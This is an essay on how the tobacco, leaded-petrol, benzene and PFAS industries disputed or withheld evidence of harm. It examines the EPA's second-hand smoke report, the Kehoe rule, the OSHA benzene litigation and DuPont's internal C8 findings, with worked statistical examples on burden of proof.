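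Some of the delay came from fixing real faults, however. Bero, a critic of the industry, acknowledges that some of its criticisms were valid and that the EPA improved the report in response. She thinks the volume of industry comments probably delayed it as well. Glantz isn't a neutral source either, since the companies had made him a target, and his paper with Landman is partly about their attacks on him. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay was due to corrections and how much to obstruction.

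The finished report classified second-hand smoke as a Group A carcinogen, meaning that it is known to cause cancer in humans. It estimated that the smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. The main human evidence was 30 studies, from eight countries, of women who had never smoked. EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), a reply to critics, notes that 24 of the 30 showed a higher risk for women married to smokers. If the smoke were harmless and each study were equally likely to show a higher or a lower risk, 24 or more would show a higher risk only about once in 1,400 times. The risk also rose with exposure in all 14 studies that tested for such a trend.

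Agreement on that scale is unlikely to be due to chance, but the studies could still all share a bias, and the critics' better arguments were about bias.

### The critics' best points

The dispute about confidence intervals drew the most attention. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and a 90% interval leaves 5%. If the pooled relative risk is 1.2 and the 90% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.41, the result counts as significant because the interval excludes 1, which means no effect. The 95% interval from the same data runs from 0.99 to 1.46, which includes 1, so by that standard the result is not significant. The EPA used the 90% interval for lung cancer, and critics accused it of changing the interval to reach a conclusion it had already chosen.

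The EPA replied that it had good reason to test only for harm. Smoking causes lung cancer, so if diluted smoke has any effect on the lungs, that effect is very unlikely to be protective. A test for harm alone, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, often corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. The agency said it had used such tests in both public drafts, and had used 90% intervals for radon, dioxin and other pollutants. For children's chest infections, where it had less prior evidence, it used a 95% interval. This is a sound defence of the method, but it does not settle whether the printed intervals had changed between drafts. If the agency had relaxed its standard after seeing the data, it would have deserved the criticism.

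Critics also pointed out that none of the 11 American studies showed a significant overall increase by the usual standard. The EPA conceded that these studies were not conclusive by themselves. Eight of the 11 pointed towards harm, which would happen by chance about one time in nine. But seven of the 11 had fewer than 45 cases, so their failure to reach significance was weak evidence of safety. Using only the American studies also meant ignoring the other 19 studies.

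In 1993 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published the article *Smoke and Mirrors*, in which Huber, Brockie and Mahajan attacked the biological argument. They wrote that the air dilutes tobacco smoke by a factor of thousands and changes its chemistry, so evidence about smokers could not simply be applied to the people around them. They allowed that second-hand smoke might be hazardous but said the data supported no definite conclusion. The article's note on Huber identified him only as a professor of medicine in Texas, but Landman and Glantz list him as a tobacco industry consultant who did paid research for the companies.

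Huber's connections do not make the argument wrong, and dose does matter in toxicology. But Philip Morris had withheld relevant evidence. Researchers at a German laboratory it bought in 1970 found that the smoke from a cigarette's burning end is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Huber and his co-authors themselves put burning-end smoke at 85% to 90% of what remains in the air. According to Bero, the company's executives decided which of the laboratory's results to release, and these studies stayed unpublished. Withholding that research fits the definition of manufactured doubt much better than the published criticism does.

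In 1994 Elizabeth Fontham and colleagues published what was then the largest study of its kind, covering women in five American cities. They found significant increases in risk from exposure at home, at work and in social settings, after allowing for diet and other likely confounders. These results answered the complaint about American data, weakened the one about diet, and made the choice between 90% and 95% confidence intervals matter much less.

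The objection about size held up better. In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, published a large European study. It found that lung cancer risk was 16% higher for people married to smokers and 17% higher for those exposed at work. Both figures were below the range Peto and Doll had suggested, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Small biases can greatly change estimates of an effect this small, so any exact number of deaths, including the EPA's 3,000, is uncertain. Peto and Doll had said in 1986 that the smoke must be assumed to cause some lung cancers, but that nobody could estimate precisely how many.

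Publication bias is also a fair concern. The industry argued that pooled estimates are too high because journals favour significant results. Bero calls this argument invalid because about a fifth of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported nonsignificant findings. But she also reports that such findings took about two years longer to appear, so a review at any given time would tend to include too few of them.

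### The ruling that lasted four years

Tobacco growers and manufacturers, including Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds, sued the EPA in North Carolina, and the federal trial court ruled in their favour on 17 July 1998. According to ELR's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (2002), the judge held that the agency had broken the law under which it studied indoor air. Bero describes the successful attack as procedural and maintains that the science was valid.

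In December 2002 the federal appeals court for the region threw the decision out. It held that the trial court should never have heard the case, because the report had no legal consequences and so was not a "final agency action", the kind of decision a court may review. The appeals court did not decide whether the EPA had assessed the evidence properly.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which had backed the tobacco companies, objected to that outcome in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*. It argued that a business should be able to challenge a government finding that its product causes cancer, because such a finding can badly damage the business. The argument has merit, since an agency's report can do great damage even if it has no legal effect. The earlier ruling also had practical effects. Bero's chapter describes it as part of a campaign that kept the assessment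 in doubt until 2002 and delayed laws to protect non-smokers.

### A threshold above the answer

When the cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, they said there was "no proof" without saying what would count as proof. In the 1990s Philip Morris offered a definition. In a strategy document, the company reasoned that the EPA's credibility could be defeated, but not over second-hand smoke alone, and that all the agency's enemies should attack it at the same time. The company therefore needed a cause that other industries could share, and it chose "sound science".

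UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises what two UCSF researchers found in Philip Morris's papers. The company hired public relations firms to help create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which was meant to look like a grassroots body of scientists and policymakers. TASSC was a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent but is created or paid by an industry. Its members could criticise research on many subjects, which made its interest in tobacco harder to see. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, TASSC called unfavourable research on second-hand smoke "junk science".

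In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "good epidemiological practices", a set of standards that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first drafted. Under the company's version, officials would disregard any relative risk below 2 as too weak to justify action. Between 1994 and 2000, seminars in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China covered the standards. The seminars appeared independent, but Philip Morris had a connection to all of them. The company was particularly concerned about the IARC study, which was then under way.

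Such a threshold would have settled the question before the results came in. If the true relative risk is 1.3, a better study is more likely to detect the harm but less likely to produce a figure above 2:

| Lung cancer patients in the study | Chance of a significant increase | Chance of an estimate above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | about 11% | about 12% |
| 200 | about 33% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | about 92% | practically none |

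(The table assumes two healthy people for every patient, half of the healthy people exposed, and no bias.) A study could pass the threshold only if it was small and chance inflated its result. The 16% increase that IARC eventually reported would have failed it no matter how many patients the researchers had recruited.

A relative risk of 2 does matter in some lawsuits. At that level, half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure. Above it, a particular patient's illness is more likely than not due to the exposure, if nothing else distinguishes her from the others. At a relative risk of 1.3, the share is about 23%, so she would probably lose. But a regulator needs to estimate how many illnesses a rule would prevent, and can do that without knowing which patients would be spared. With the disease rates used earlier, a standard of proof that ignored every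 relative risk below 2 could ignore almost 5,000 extra cases a year among 50 million exposed people.

Much of the rest of the programme was hard to fault. Jonathan Samet and Thomas Burke, two American public-health researchers, observed that one industry-backed set of criteria had much in common with the principles of good epidemiology. They worried about how the industry intended to use the criteria. Careful measurement and a search for confounders improve any study, but no single study can satisfy every requirement, so an official who insists on all of them can reject any study. A demand for better evidence therefore can't be judged by its wording alone, whether it is directed at epidemiologists or at critics asked to show that an AI system adds to existing risks.

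Managers at British American Tobacco, a rival of Philip Morris, wanted European law to require "structured risk assessment". In a 1995 company document, quoted in Bero's chapter, they said they expected strict rules for judging evidence to prevent governments from restricting smoking in public on the basis of risk. By then the industry knew that second-hand smoke was harmful.

The proposal for a relative-risk threshold failed. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, the study UCSF was summarising, found that the European Union had adopted no resolution on the proposed practices by late 2000. The industry had more success in Washington, where it worked behind other businesses to promote laws on scientific data. In 1998 Congress gave the public access to data from federally funded research, and a 2000 law required federal agencies to set quality standards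 for the information they publish. Both measures were added to spending bills and passed without a hearing. Openness and quality are good aims, but Bero points out that the access and quality standards applied to government-funded research and not to industry-funded research.

Hidden campaigns of this sort also make life harder for honest sceptics, because once readers know that a company has secretly paid for some of the doubt, they have reason to suspect the rest. Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, says that when his journal asked for papers about organised political threats to epidemiology, all the submissions were complaints about anti-smoking activists and none were about industry or government. There were too few submissions to show which threat was greater.

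### Who concluded that it was harmless?

A busy official is more likely to read a review of the evidence than 30 studies. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. They scored each for quality and recorded its conclusion, topic and year, whether it had been peer reviewed, and whether its authors had links to the tobacco industry. They expected the reviews that found no harm to be of lower quality.

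| Authors' links | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| None found | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Only a link to the industry predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% interval 16.4 to 476.5). Linked authors were about seven times more likely to find no harm (94% against 13%), not 88 times, as the *British Medical Journal*'s news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, stated. Odds compare the number of reviews that found no harm with the number that did not, which was 29 to 2 for linked authors and 10 to 65 for the others. The ratio between two groups' odds grows very large when nearly everyone in one group agrees. The interval is wide because only two reviews by linked authors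 concluded otherwise.

In the dispute over second-hand smoke, this is the clearest measurement of a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored work to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. The study could have missed even a large effect of quality, because the odds ratio for quality was 1.5, with an interval from less than 0.1 to 67.5. The companies may also have hired people who already doubted the danger, as the drug companies did with heart researchers, so the study does not show that money changed anyone's mind.

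The effect on readers is much the same either way. A reader who counted the reviews would have found that 39 of 106 concluded second-hand smoke was not harmful, enough to suggest a real division among experts. If reviews by the industry's authors are left out, the count falls to 10 of 75. Few readers could have left them out, because three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

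## Leaded petrol and benzene: requiring critics to show the harm

Almost thirty years before the cigarette companies published their "Frank Statement", the makers of leaded petrol took a similar position, saying their product would stay on sale until somebody showed that it was dangerous. No court upheld federal limits on lead in petrol on health grounds until 1976. With benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, it was the Supreme Court that demanded evidence of harm. In 1980 it struck down a stricter workplace limit because the regulator had not shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. The regulator reissued the stricter limit in 1987.

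### The conference of 1925

Tetraethyl lead went on sale in early 1923 as a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking and let them run more efficiently. The concentrated liquid was very dangerous to the people who made and mixed it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* recounts that in 1924 workers at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell ill, most of them with convulsions, and five died. The makers stopped sales on 5 May 1925, and two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on the additive's dangers.

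Everyone there agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop, but they disagreed about exhaust fumes, which would expose the whole population to small amounts of lead but had not yet made anybody recognisably ill. In a speech the month before, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed.

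Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate the plants, answered for the industry. He said that distribution of leaded petrol would stop immediately if anyone could show "an actual hazard" from the exhaust, but that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later called this the Kehoe rule, and Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces its influence over the next forty years. A New York hospital doctor, de M. Touart, proposed the opposite burden of proof. He argued that because leaded petrol was under suspicion, it should stay off the market until somebody showed conclusively that it was not poisonous.

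Kehoe's offer had no legal force and did not specify what evidence would be enough, though it sounded fair. Loeb pointed out that it suited Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents, whether or not the exhaust was harmful. If the exhaust was harmless, the company had been right to carry on, and if not, it could keep selling leaded petrol for the many years it would take to prove the harm.

The critics had little evidence of their own. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from government studies the companies had sponsored. The delegates therefore asked for an inquiry funded entirely with public money, and a committee of seven experts reported in January 1926. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided proper regulations controlled it. It also warned that widespread use might create a greater hazard, and that the slight storage of lead it had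 observed might cause chronic disease after longer exposure. A few months of work could not settle that, so the committee asked for the investigation to continue.

The Public Health Service declined to pay for further studies. Kehoe had advised that, without evidence of immediate danger, the industry should bear the cost. Sales of leaded petrol resumed in June 1926, and many reports mistook the committee's finding that harm was not proven for a finding that the petrol was safe. According to Nriagu, the industry took care to preserve that impression.

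### A field with one main laboratory

Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl Corporation and director of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He told the university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on health standards for lead. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that the laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the additive's makers and distributors.

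The cigarette companies faced many independent researchers and never had such control. In the terms of Weatherall and colleagues' model, a propagandist for lead had few honest scientists to outweigh. A company in that position hardly needs selective sharing, because it can choose which questions anyone studies.

American doctors did know about lead poisoning from other sources. According to *Round and Round It Goes*, dozens of articles described poisoned children, and by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted leaded paint. But most of the articles described children ill enough to be in hospital, so they provided little evidence about the effects of breathing a small amount of lead every day for decades. Only a long study of the general population could measure those effects, and the industry was paying for nearly all of that research.

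Industry funding does not make Kehoe's results false. Nriagu credits him with advancing workplace safety by using a maximum safe concentration to manage exposure. Nriagu also believes that the industry kept calling for research mainly to generate uncertainty, but he quotes no internal paper in which Kehoe or his sponsors admit that the exhaust was dangerous. The evidence of intent is therefore much weaker than it is for cigarettes. The weaknesses in Kehoe's reasoning are easier to establish than intent.

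### What "normal" meant

Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the environment and that everybody absorbed a "normal" amount. He measured volunteers' lead intake and excretion and found that the two usually came into balance. He also held that poisoning began only above a threshold, and said it had not been found in infants and young children below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

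The balance was real, but it was not evidence of safety. Suppose a person absorbs I micrograms of lead a day and excretes a fixed fraction, k, of the amount stored in the body. The store stops growing when it reaches

B = I ÷ k.

If k is one-thousandth, a person who absorbs 30 micrograms of lead a day will settle at a store of 30,000 micrograms, and a person who absorbs 60 will settle at 60,000. Both are in balance, though one carries twice as much lead. Balance shows only that the store has stopped growing, not whether a store of that size does damage.

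Kehoe's use of the word "normal" had a similar flaw. The people whose lead levels he called normal already took in industrial lead from their food and the air, so he was treating typical levels as natural. He had no unexposed group to compare them with, and without one a study can miss most of a real effect. Suppose an illness strikes 10 in 1,000 people who have no lead in their blood, and each microgram of lead per 100 grams of blood adds 0.2 cases per 1,000. People with 20 micrograms will have 14 cases per 1,000, and people with 25 will have 15. The relative risk between these two groups is about 1.07, which few researchers could distinguish from chance. Compared with people who had no lead, the second group's relative risk is 1.5.

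Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had no unexposed group for comparison, so he used geochemical evidence to estimate how much lead people would have carried before industry spread it. According to Caltech, most people then believed that natural and industrial sources contributed roughly equal amounts. In a September 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that Americans carried around 100 times the natural amount.

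Patterson's figures for air show how much the apparent danger depended on the baseline. City air then contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. That was a hundredth of the concentration Kehoe considered safe, and about 2,000 times the level Patterson estimated for preindustrial air. Both comparisons used much the same measurement. Patterson told the Senate subcommittee in 1966 that people who wanted to sell lead additives would interpret such data differently from people who wanted to protect public health.

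Patterson had shown that typical lead levels were not natural, which removed the main reason for assuming they were harmless, but he had not shown that they made people ill. He suspected that lead below Kehoe's threshold did damage that doctors would find difficult or impossible to detect, but other researchers would have to look for it. Kehoe still told the Senate in 1966 that lead poisoning was no longer an urgent problem.

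### How much could the government have done sooner?

At the 1925 conference, Cumming said that no federal law let his service control such a product, even if it proved injurious to health. That remained true for 45 years. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, a congressman assured the House in 1970 that the new Clean Air Act would for the first time let the government order lead out of petrol. Better evidence in 1940 would therefore not have allowed a federal agency to act, though it might have persuaded Congress to pass a law earlier. Ethyl Corporation had adopted safety measures in its plants partly to avoid legislation, and public confidence in the product made a law seem unnecessary. The gap in the law and the industry's influence both contributed to the 45-year delay, and no one can say how much of it each caused.

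The delay is easier to trace after 1970. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits and proposed them in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that Hanson, the official who coordinated the proposal, had trouble finding scientists willing to support it in public, and that those who did had few published studies to back them. The EPA relied on signs that lead disturbed the making of blood, particularly above 40 micrograms, half of Kehoe's threshold for children. It considered these changes an early stage of more serious harm. The evidence really was thin, but one reason was that the industry had paid for most of the research.

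The agency then revised its analysis and proposed the limits again in January 1973. It issued the final rule that November, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court-ordered deadline. The rule required refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all the petrol they produced. The makers of the additive sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit overturned the rule by two votes to one in December 1974. The full court of nine reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

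The Clean Air Act let the EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Ethyl Corporation argued that this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. The majority disagreed, reasoning that a town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm later misses it. The more severe the harm would be, the less probable it has to be to justify action. The threshold p > B ÷ (B + H) rests on the same reasoning. The agency still needed a rational basis in the evidence, and the court said it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

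Ethyl Corporation also argued that regulators could act only if lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. The court answered with an example in which air and food each put 30 micrograms of lead into a person's blood. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is. Under the companies' test, a regulator would have to judge each source separately and could not restrict either, so petrol would have been protected even if everyone agreed that the total was poisonous.

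The majority gave several reasons for not waiting for certainty. Lead emissions had been at their current level for 20 years at most, so nobody had yet breathed them for a lifetime. Researchers could not ethically get results sooner by giving people large doses. Exposure was also so widespread that they could find no valid control group. The lack of a valid comparison had weakened Kehoe's research, and the majority treated it as a reason to act without one.

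In the 1970s J. F. Cole, who defended leaded petrol, made a better argument than Ethyl Corporation's lawyers did. He complained that critics wanted industry to prove lead safe but never defined "proof", and he argued that nobody can be certain any substance is absolutely harmless. The cigarette companies' claim of "no proof" had the same fault. But Cole also concluded that leaded petrol was safe as far as anyone could tell with the measurement techniques of the day, and he undermined that conclusion by admitting that the effects were unknown where those techniques were inadequate.

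Some of the phase-down had nothing to do with this dispute. In January 1973 the EPA required refiners to make some lead-free petrol solely because lead was incompatible with catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. Most new American cars of 1975 and 1976 had converters. Demand for leaded petrol would have fallen as people replaced their old cars, even if the companies had won the argument about health.

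### Benzene at 10 parts per million

The benzene dispute began with much better evidence that the substance could kill. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, limited benzene in air to 10 parts per million (ppm). By 1976 its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), considered the link with leukaemia conclusive. But the workers studied had breathed high concentrations. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm without showing how dangerous 10 ppm was.

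OSHA based its benzene rule on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA presumed that no level of exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down.

The Supreme Court upheld that decision in July 1980 by five votes to four. Stevens (1980) wrote the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. He reasoned that a safe workplace does not have to be free of all risk, so before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that the existing limit left workers at "significant risk" and that a lower one would reduce it.

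OSHA only had to show that a significant risk probably existed, not that benzene would probably kill any given worker. Even a small risk could be significant. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance. OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It erred by making no finding of significant risk.

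The evidence at low exposures was sparse. OSHA had first relied on a NIOSH study of two Ohio factories, whose interim report had understated how much benzene the workers breathed. That left one study by Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one in 900 such studies. But the men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and nobody in the more heavily exposed group had died of leukaemia, so the researchers did not claim to have shown that benzene caused the deaths.

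A study of that size could not have shown much either way. Even if benzene had made leukaemia five times as common, only one death would have been expected, and more than a third of such studies would have found none. Researchers would have needed to follow more than 30,000 workers for as long as Dow's to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. OSHA's figures suggested only about 35,000 people would breathe less benzene under the new rule, and few of them worked near the 10 ppm limit. In one survey of 496 petrochemical workers, only seven were exposed to between 5 and 10 ppm. OSHA's critics could therefore truthfully say that it had no direct evidence at that level, and further research on American workers might not have produced any.

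OSHA could have estimated the risk by extrapolating from higher exposures. An industry witness had done so, and calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low and maintained that nobody could quantify the benefit precisely. Over a 45-year working life, two deaths every six years come to 15, or one for every 2,000 workers. Although that is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant, OSHA might have been able to meet his test with the industry's own figure.

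Opponents of the benzene standard also objected to its cost. OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment. A 1981 article in the policy magazine Regulation cited an estimate of $18.9 million for each cancer death the standard would avert, and contrasted this with values of up to $5 million that other studies had placed on preventing an accidental death. But the cost per death averted depends on how many deaths the standard averts, which was the number in dispute. If the true risk were ten times higher, the cost per death averted would fall to $1.89 million.

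### Counting the deaths

In September 1987 OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in *Benzene* (1987), which took effect on 10 December. By then researchers could supply the figures that had been missing in 1978. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987) estimated how much benzene each worker in a group had breathed over the years and related that amount to deaths. The workers had died of leukaemia 3.4 times as often as expected (95% interval 1.5 to 6.4).

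William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine then estimated how many people the delay would kill. Their study, *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, combined the number of workers exposed in seven kinds of job with the results of three studies relating dose to disease. These implied that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause 44 to 152 extra leukaemia deaths, evidently per 1,000 workers. They assumed that smaller or shorter exposures would cause proportionately fewer. In simplified form,

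extra deaths = workers × average exposure in ppm × years × risk per ppm-year.

At the lower figure, the risk is about 0.1 deaths per 1,000 workers for each year of exposure to 1 ppm. Nicholson and Landrigan estimated that 9,600 people were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm at work. If, for illustration, they averaged 3 ppm for nine years, about 25 of them would eventually die of leukaemia as a result. The full calculation gave 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths from exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987, and deaths from other blood diseases would probably add to that total.

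The highest figure is about 16 times the lowest. The three studies' estimates of risk differ by a factor of only about 3.5, so other uncertainties must account for the rest, probably including how much benzene people breathed. The calculation also assumes that risk falls in a straight line with exposure, which nobody had been able to test directly at low levels. It includes 370 workers exposed to more than 10 ppm, which was already above the legal limit, so better enforcement might have helped them more than a stricter rule. The estimate is good evidence that the delay caused deaths, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

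It also does not show who was responsible. Litigation took up about two and a half of the nine and a half years between the two rules, and OSHA spent the other seven preparing its second attempt. The Supreme Court had not required certainty or an exact number of deaths, so its decision alone does not explain why the second attempt took so long. OSHA spent some of that time gathering better evidence, and President Reagan, who had promised lighter regulation, was in office for most of it. The industry's central claim, that OSHA had not measured the risk at 10 ppm, was correct. Little in the court record amounts to manufactured doubt, but a demand for numbers still helped keep the old limit in force for years.

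OSHA's eventual risk estimates supported a stricter limit than the one it chose. According to The Synergist (2016), a magazine for workplace health specialists, OSHA's 1987 analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, ten times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA chose 1 ppm because it judged that a lower limit was not feasible for industry. NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, later reported that outside experts wanted OSHA to reconsider the limit after a new study linked benzene to reduced blood-cell counts in workers. Chemical and oil industry groups said they needed to analyse the study before commenting. The limit in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, is still 1 ppm.

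## PFAS and glyphosate: evidence held or written by the manufacturer

OSHA and the oil companies argued over benzene studies that both sides could read. The makers of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, kept much of the evidence in their own files. Monsanto, which made the weedkiller glyphosate, appears to have helped write a reassuring review that three outside scientists signed. Under American law, a company could sell PFAS until someone showed that they caused harm, but it needed the government's approval before it could sell a pesticide, so the maker of glyphosate already carried the burden of proof.

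### What 3M and DuPont knew

PFAS repel oil and water, and companies have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, fabric treatments and firefighting foam. They barely break down in nature or in the body. Of the more than 12,000 variants, researchers know the most about PFOS and PFOA. DuPont bought PFOA, which its staff called C8, from 3M and used it to make Teflon.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal documents from 1961 to 2006 with the published research. In 1961 Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief toxicologist, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 it gave two dogs a single dose of 450 milligrams, and both died two days later. In 1990 it linked C8 to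 testicular tumours in rats. According to Gaber and colleagues, DuPont did not publish its evidence of toxicity in scientific journals or give it to the EPA when legally required.

According to the paper's summary, the companies were forty years ahead of public-health researchers, but its results section gives a gap of at least 21 years. The smaller figure is easier to defend, because the larger one appears to start from the 1970 finding, which concerned poisoning in laboratory tests. Evidence that a chemical can kill a dog doesn't show that traces of it in tap water cause cancer. The collection is also small, and it came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, so it may leave out documents that would help the companies.

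Some of the documents show how DuPont handled unfavorable results. In 1978 the company's doctor, Y. L. Power, reviewed 31 workers exposed to C8 and was "disturbed" to find borderline elevated liver readings in about 60% of them. He did not think the readings were clinically significant, and he noted that 31 people were too few for a statistically valid result. That year he also found that high liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among people who worked near Teflon as among those who worked elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories repeat the tests. The laboratories defined the normal range differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive definition. It then reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a work-related health problem.

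An invented example shows how much the choice of cutoff can matter. Suppose a laboratory calls a reading high if it is more than two standard deviations above the healthy average, and exposure raises every worker's reading by one standard deviation. About 16% of exposed workers will have high readings, or five in a group of 31, compared with about 2% of unexposed workers. If the laboratory raises the cutoff to three standard deviations, the exposed group's share drops to about 2%, or less than one worker in 31, even though the workers' livers are no healthier. DuPont had a group of unexposed workers, and it would have learned more by comparing the two groups than from any definition of normal.

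In 1980 the companies asked about workers' pregnancies. Of eight babies born to exposed women at DuPont, two had eye defects, and animal tests had already pointed to defects of that kind. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect, so two or more in eight would happen by chance only about one time in 45. That was a good reason to investigate, but far from proof of a cause. DuPont moved women away from C8 and presented the change as a precaution. A set of prepared answers for employees, dated April 1981, included the sentence "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." The word "caused" makes the sentence arguably true, but the employees who read it could not judge for themselves because they did not know about the two babies.

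### Silence in place of doubt

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the PFAS makers kept their findings quiet more than they manufactured doubt. The cigarette companies had to dispute studies that were already in the newspapers, but DuPont and 3M faced little public research on PFAS until the 1980s, and outsiders had little reason to ask for more. Withheld results are harder to counter than misleading claims because critics can't respond to findings they have never seen. Plaintiffs suing social media companies similarly complain about undisclosed internal research.

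The companies did make some misleading statements. In a 1980 communications memo, they compared C8's toxicity to table salt's. In 2006 a DuPont vice-president emailed the EPA under the heading "Urgent: EPA Action Needed". She wanted the agency to announce that Teflon-branded consumer products were safe and that PFOA had no known effects on human health. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal papers that set out a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS, so the 39 documents may understate how actively the industry tried to shape research.

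The classification also depends on how one reads a single study. Gaber and colleagues say they found no evidence that the companies funded favourable research, yet they list a 3M-funded study from 1996 that found no clinical liver disease in exposed men, though it did report abnormal enzymes that might indicate milder damage. The study could have been honest work that happened to suit its sponsor.

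### A law that required evidence before tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA authority over industrial chemicals but let the tens of thousands already in use stay on the market without requiring any tests. To order a manufacturer to test one of them, the agency had to go through a formal rulemaking and find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, that existing data were insufficient to judge that risk, and that testing was necessary. The EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could demand the tests that would supply it, and often only the manufacturer was in a position to have any.

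The Act also let the EPA require tests if companies made a chemical in large quantities and it reached many people or much of the environment. But the agency then needed evidence of exposure, and each rule could take years.

The EPA had little to work with when a company ran no tests, but section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act required companies whose tests found a substantial risk to report it. DuPont's laboratory linked C8 to tumours in rats in 1990. In 1991 the company maintained that it had no need to notify the agency about the chemical, because "no health hazards exist based on the information we have".

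In 2004 the EPA took action against DuPont for failing to report what it knew about PFOA. DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability, paying a $10.25 million penalty and agreeing to spend about $6.2 million on environmental projects. According to Gaber and colleagues, the penalty was then the largest civil penalty the government had obtained under an environmental law. DuPont had disclosed about $1 billion a year in revenue from PFOA, so the whole settlement equalled about six days' sales. At an assumed profit margin of 5%, the company would have earned the money back from PFOA in about four months. A penalty of that size does little to discourage a company from keeping quiet for years, particularly if it may never be caught.

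### The C8 Science Panel

A private lawsuit produced much better evidence. In 2001 residents who drank water contaminated by DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia began a class action, known as the *Leach* case. Under a settlement the court approved in 2005, DuPont paid for a study of the residents' health but did not control it. The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, who became the C8 Science Panel. A separate project, also paid for under the settlement, collected medical histories and blood samples from about 69,000 people, more than 2,000 times the number of workers Power had reviewed.

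The panel had to decide, for each disease, whether there was a "probable link" with C8. The settlement defined this as a connection that was more likely than not among the residents, which is close to the preponderance standard. DuPont agreed in advance not to dispute that C8 could cause any disease that met the test, and the residents agreed to give up their claims over diseases that did not. Neither side could therefore reopen the general question after the panel had answered it, although DuPont could still argue that something else had made a particular resident ill.

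In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links with six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy

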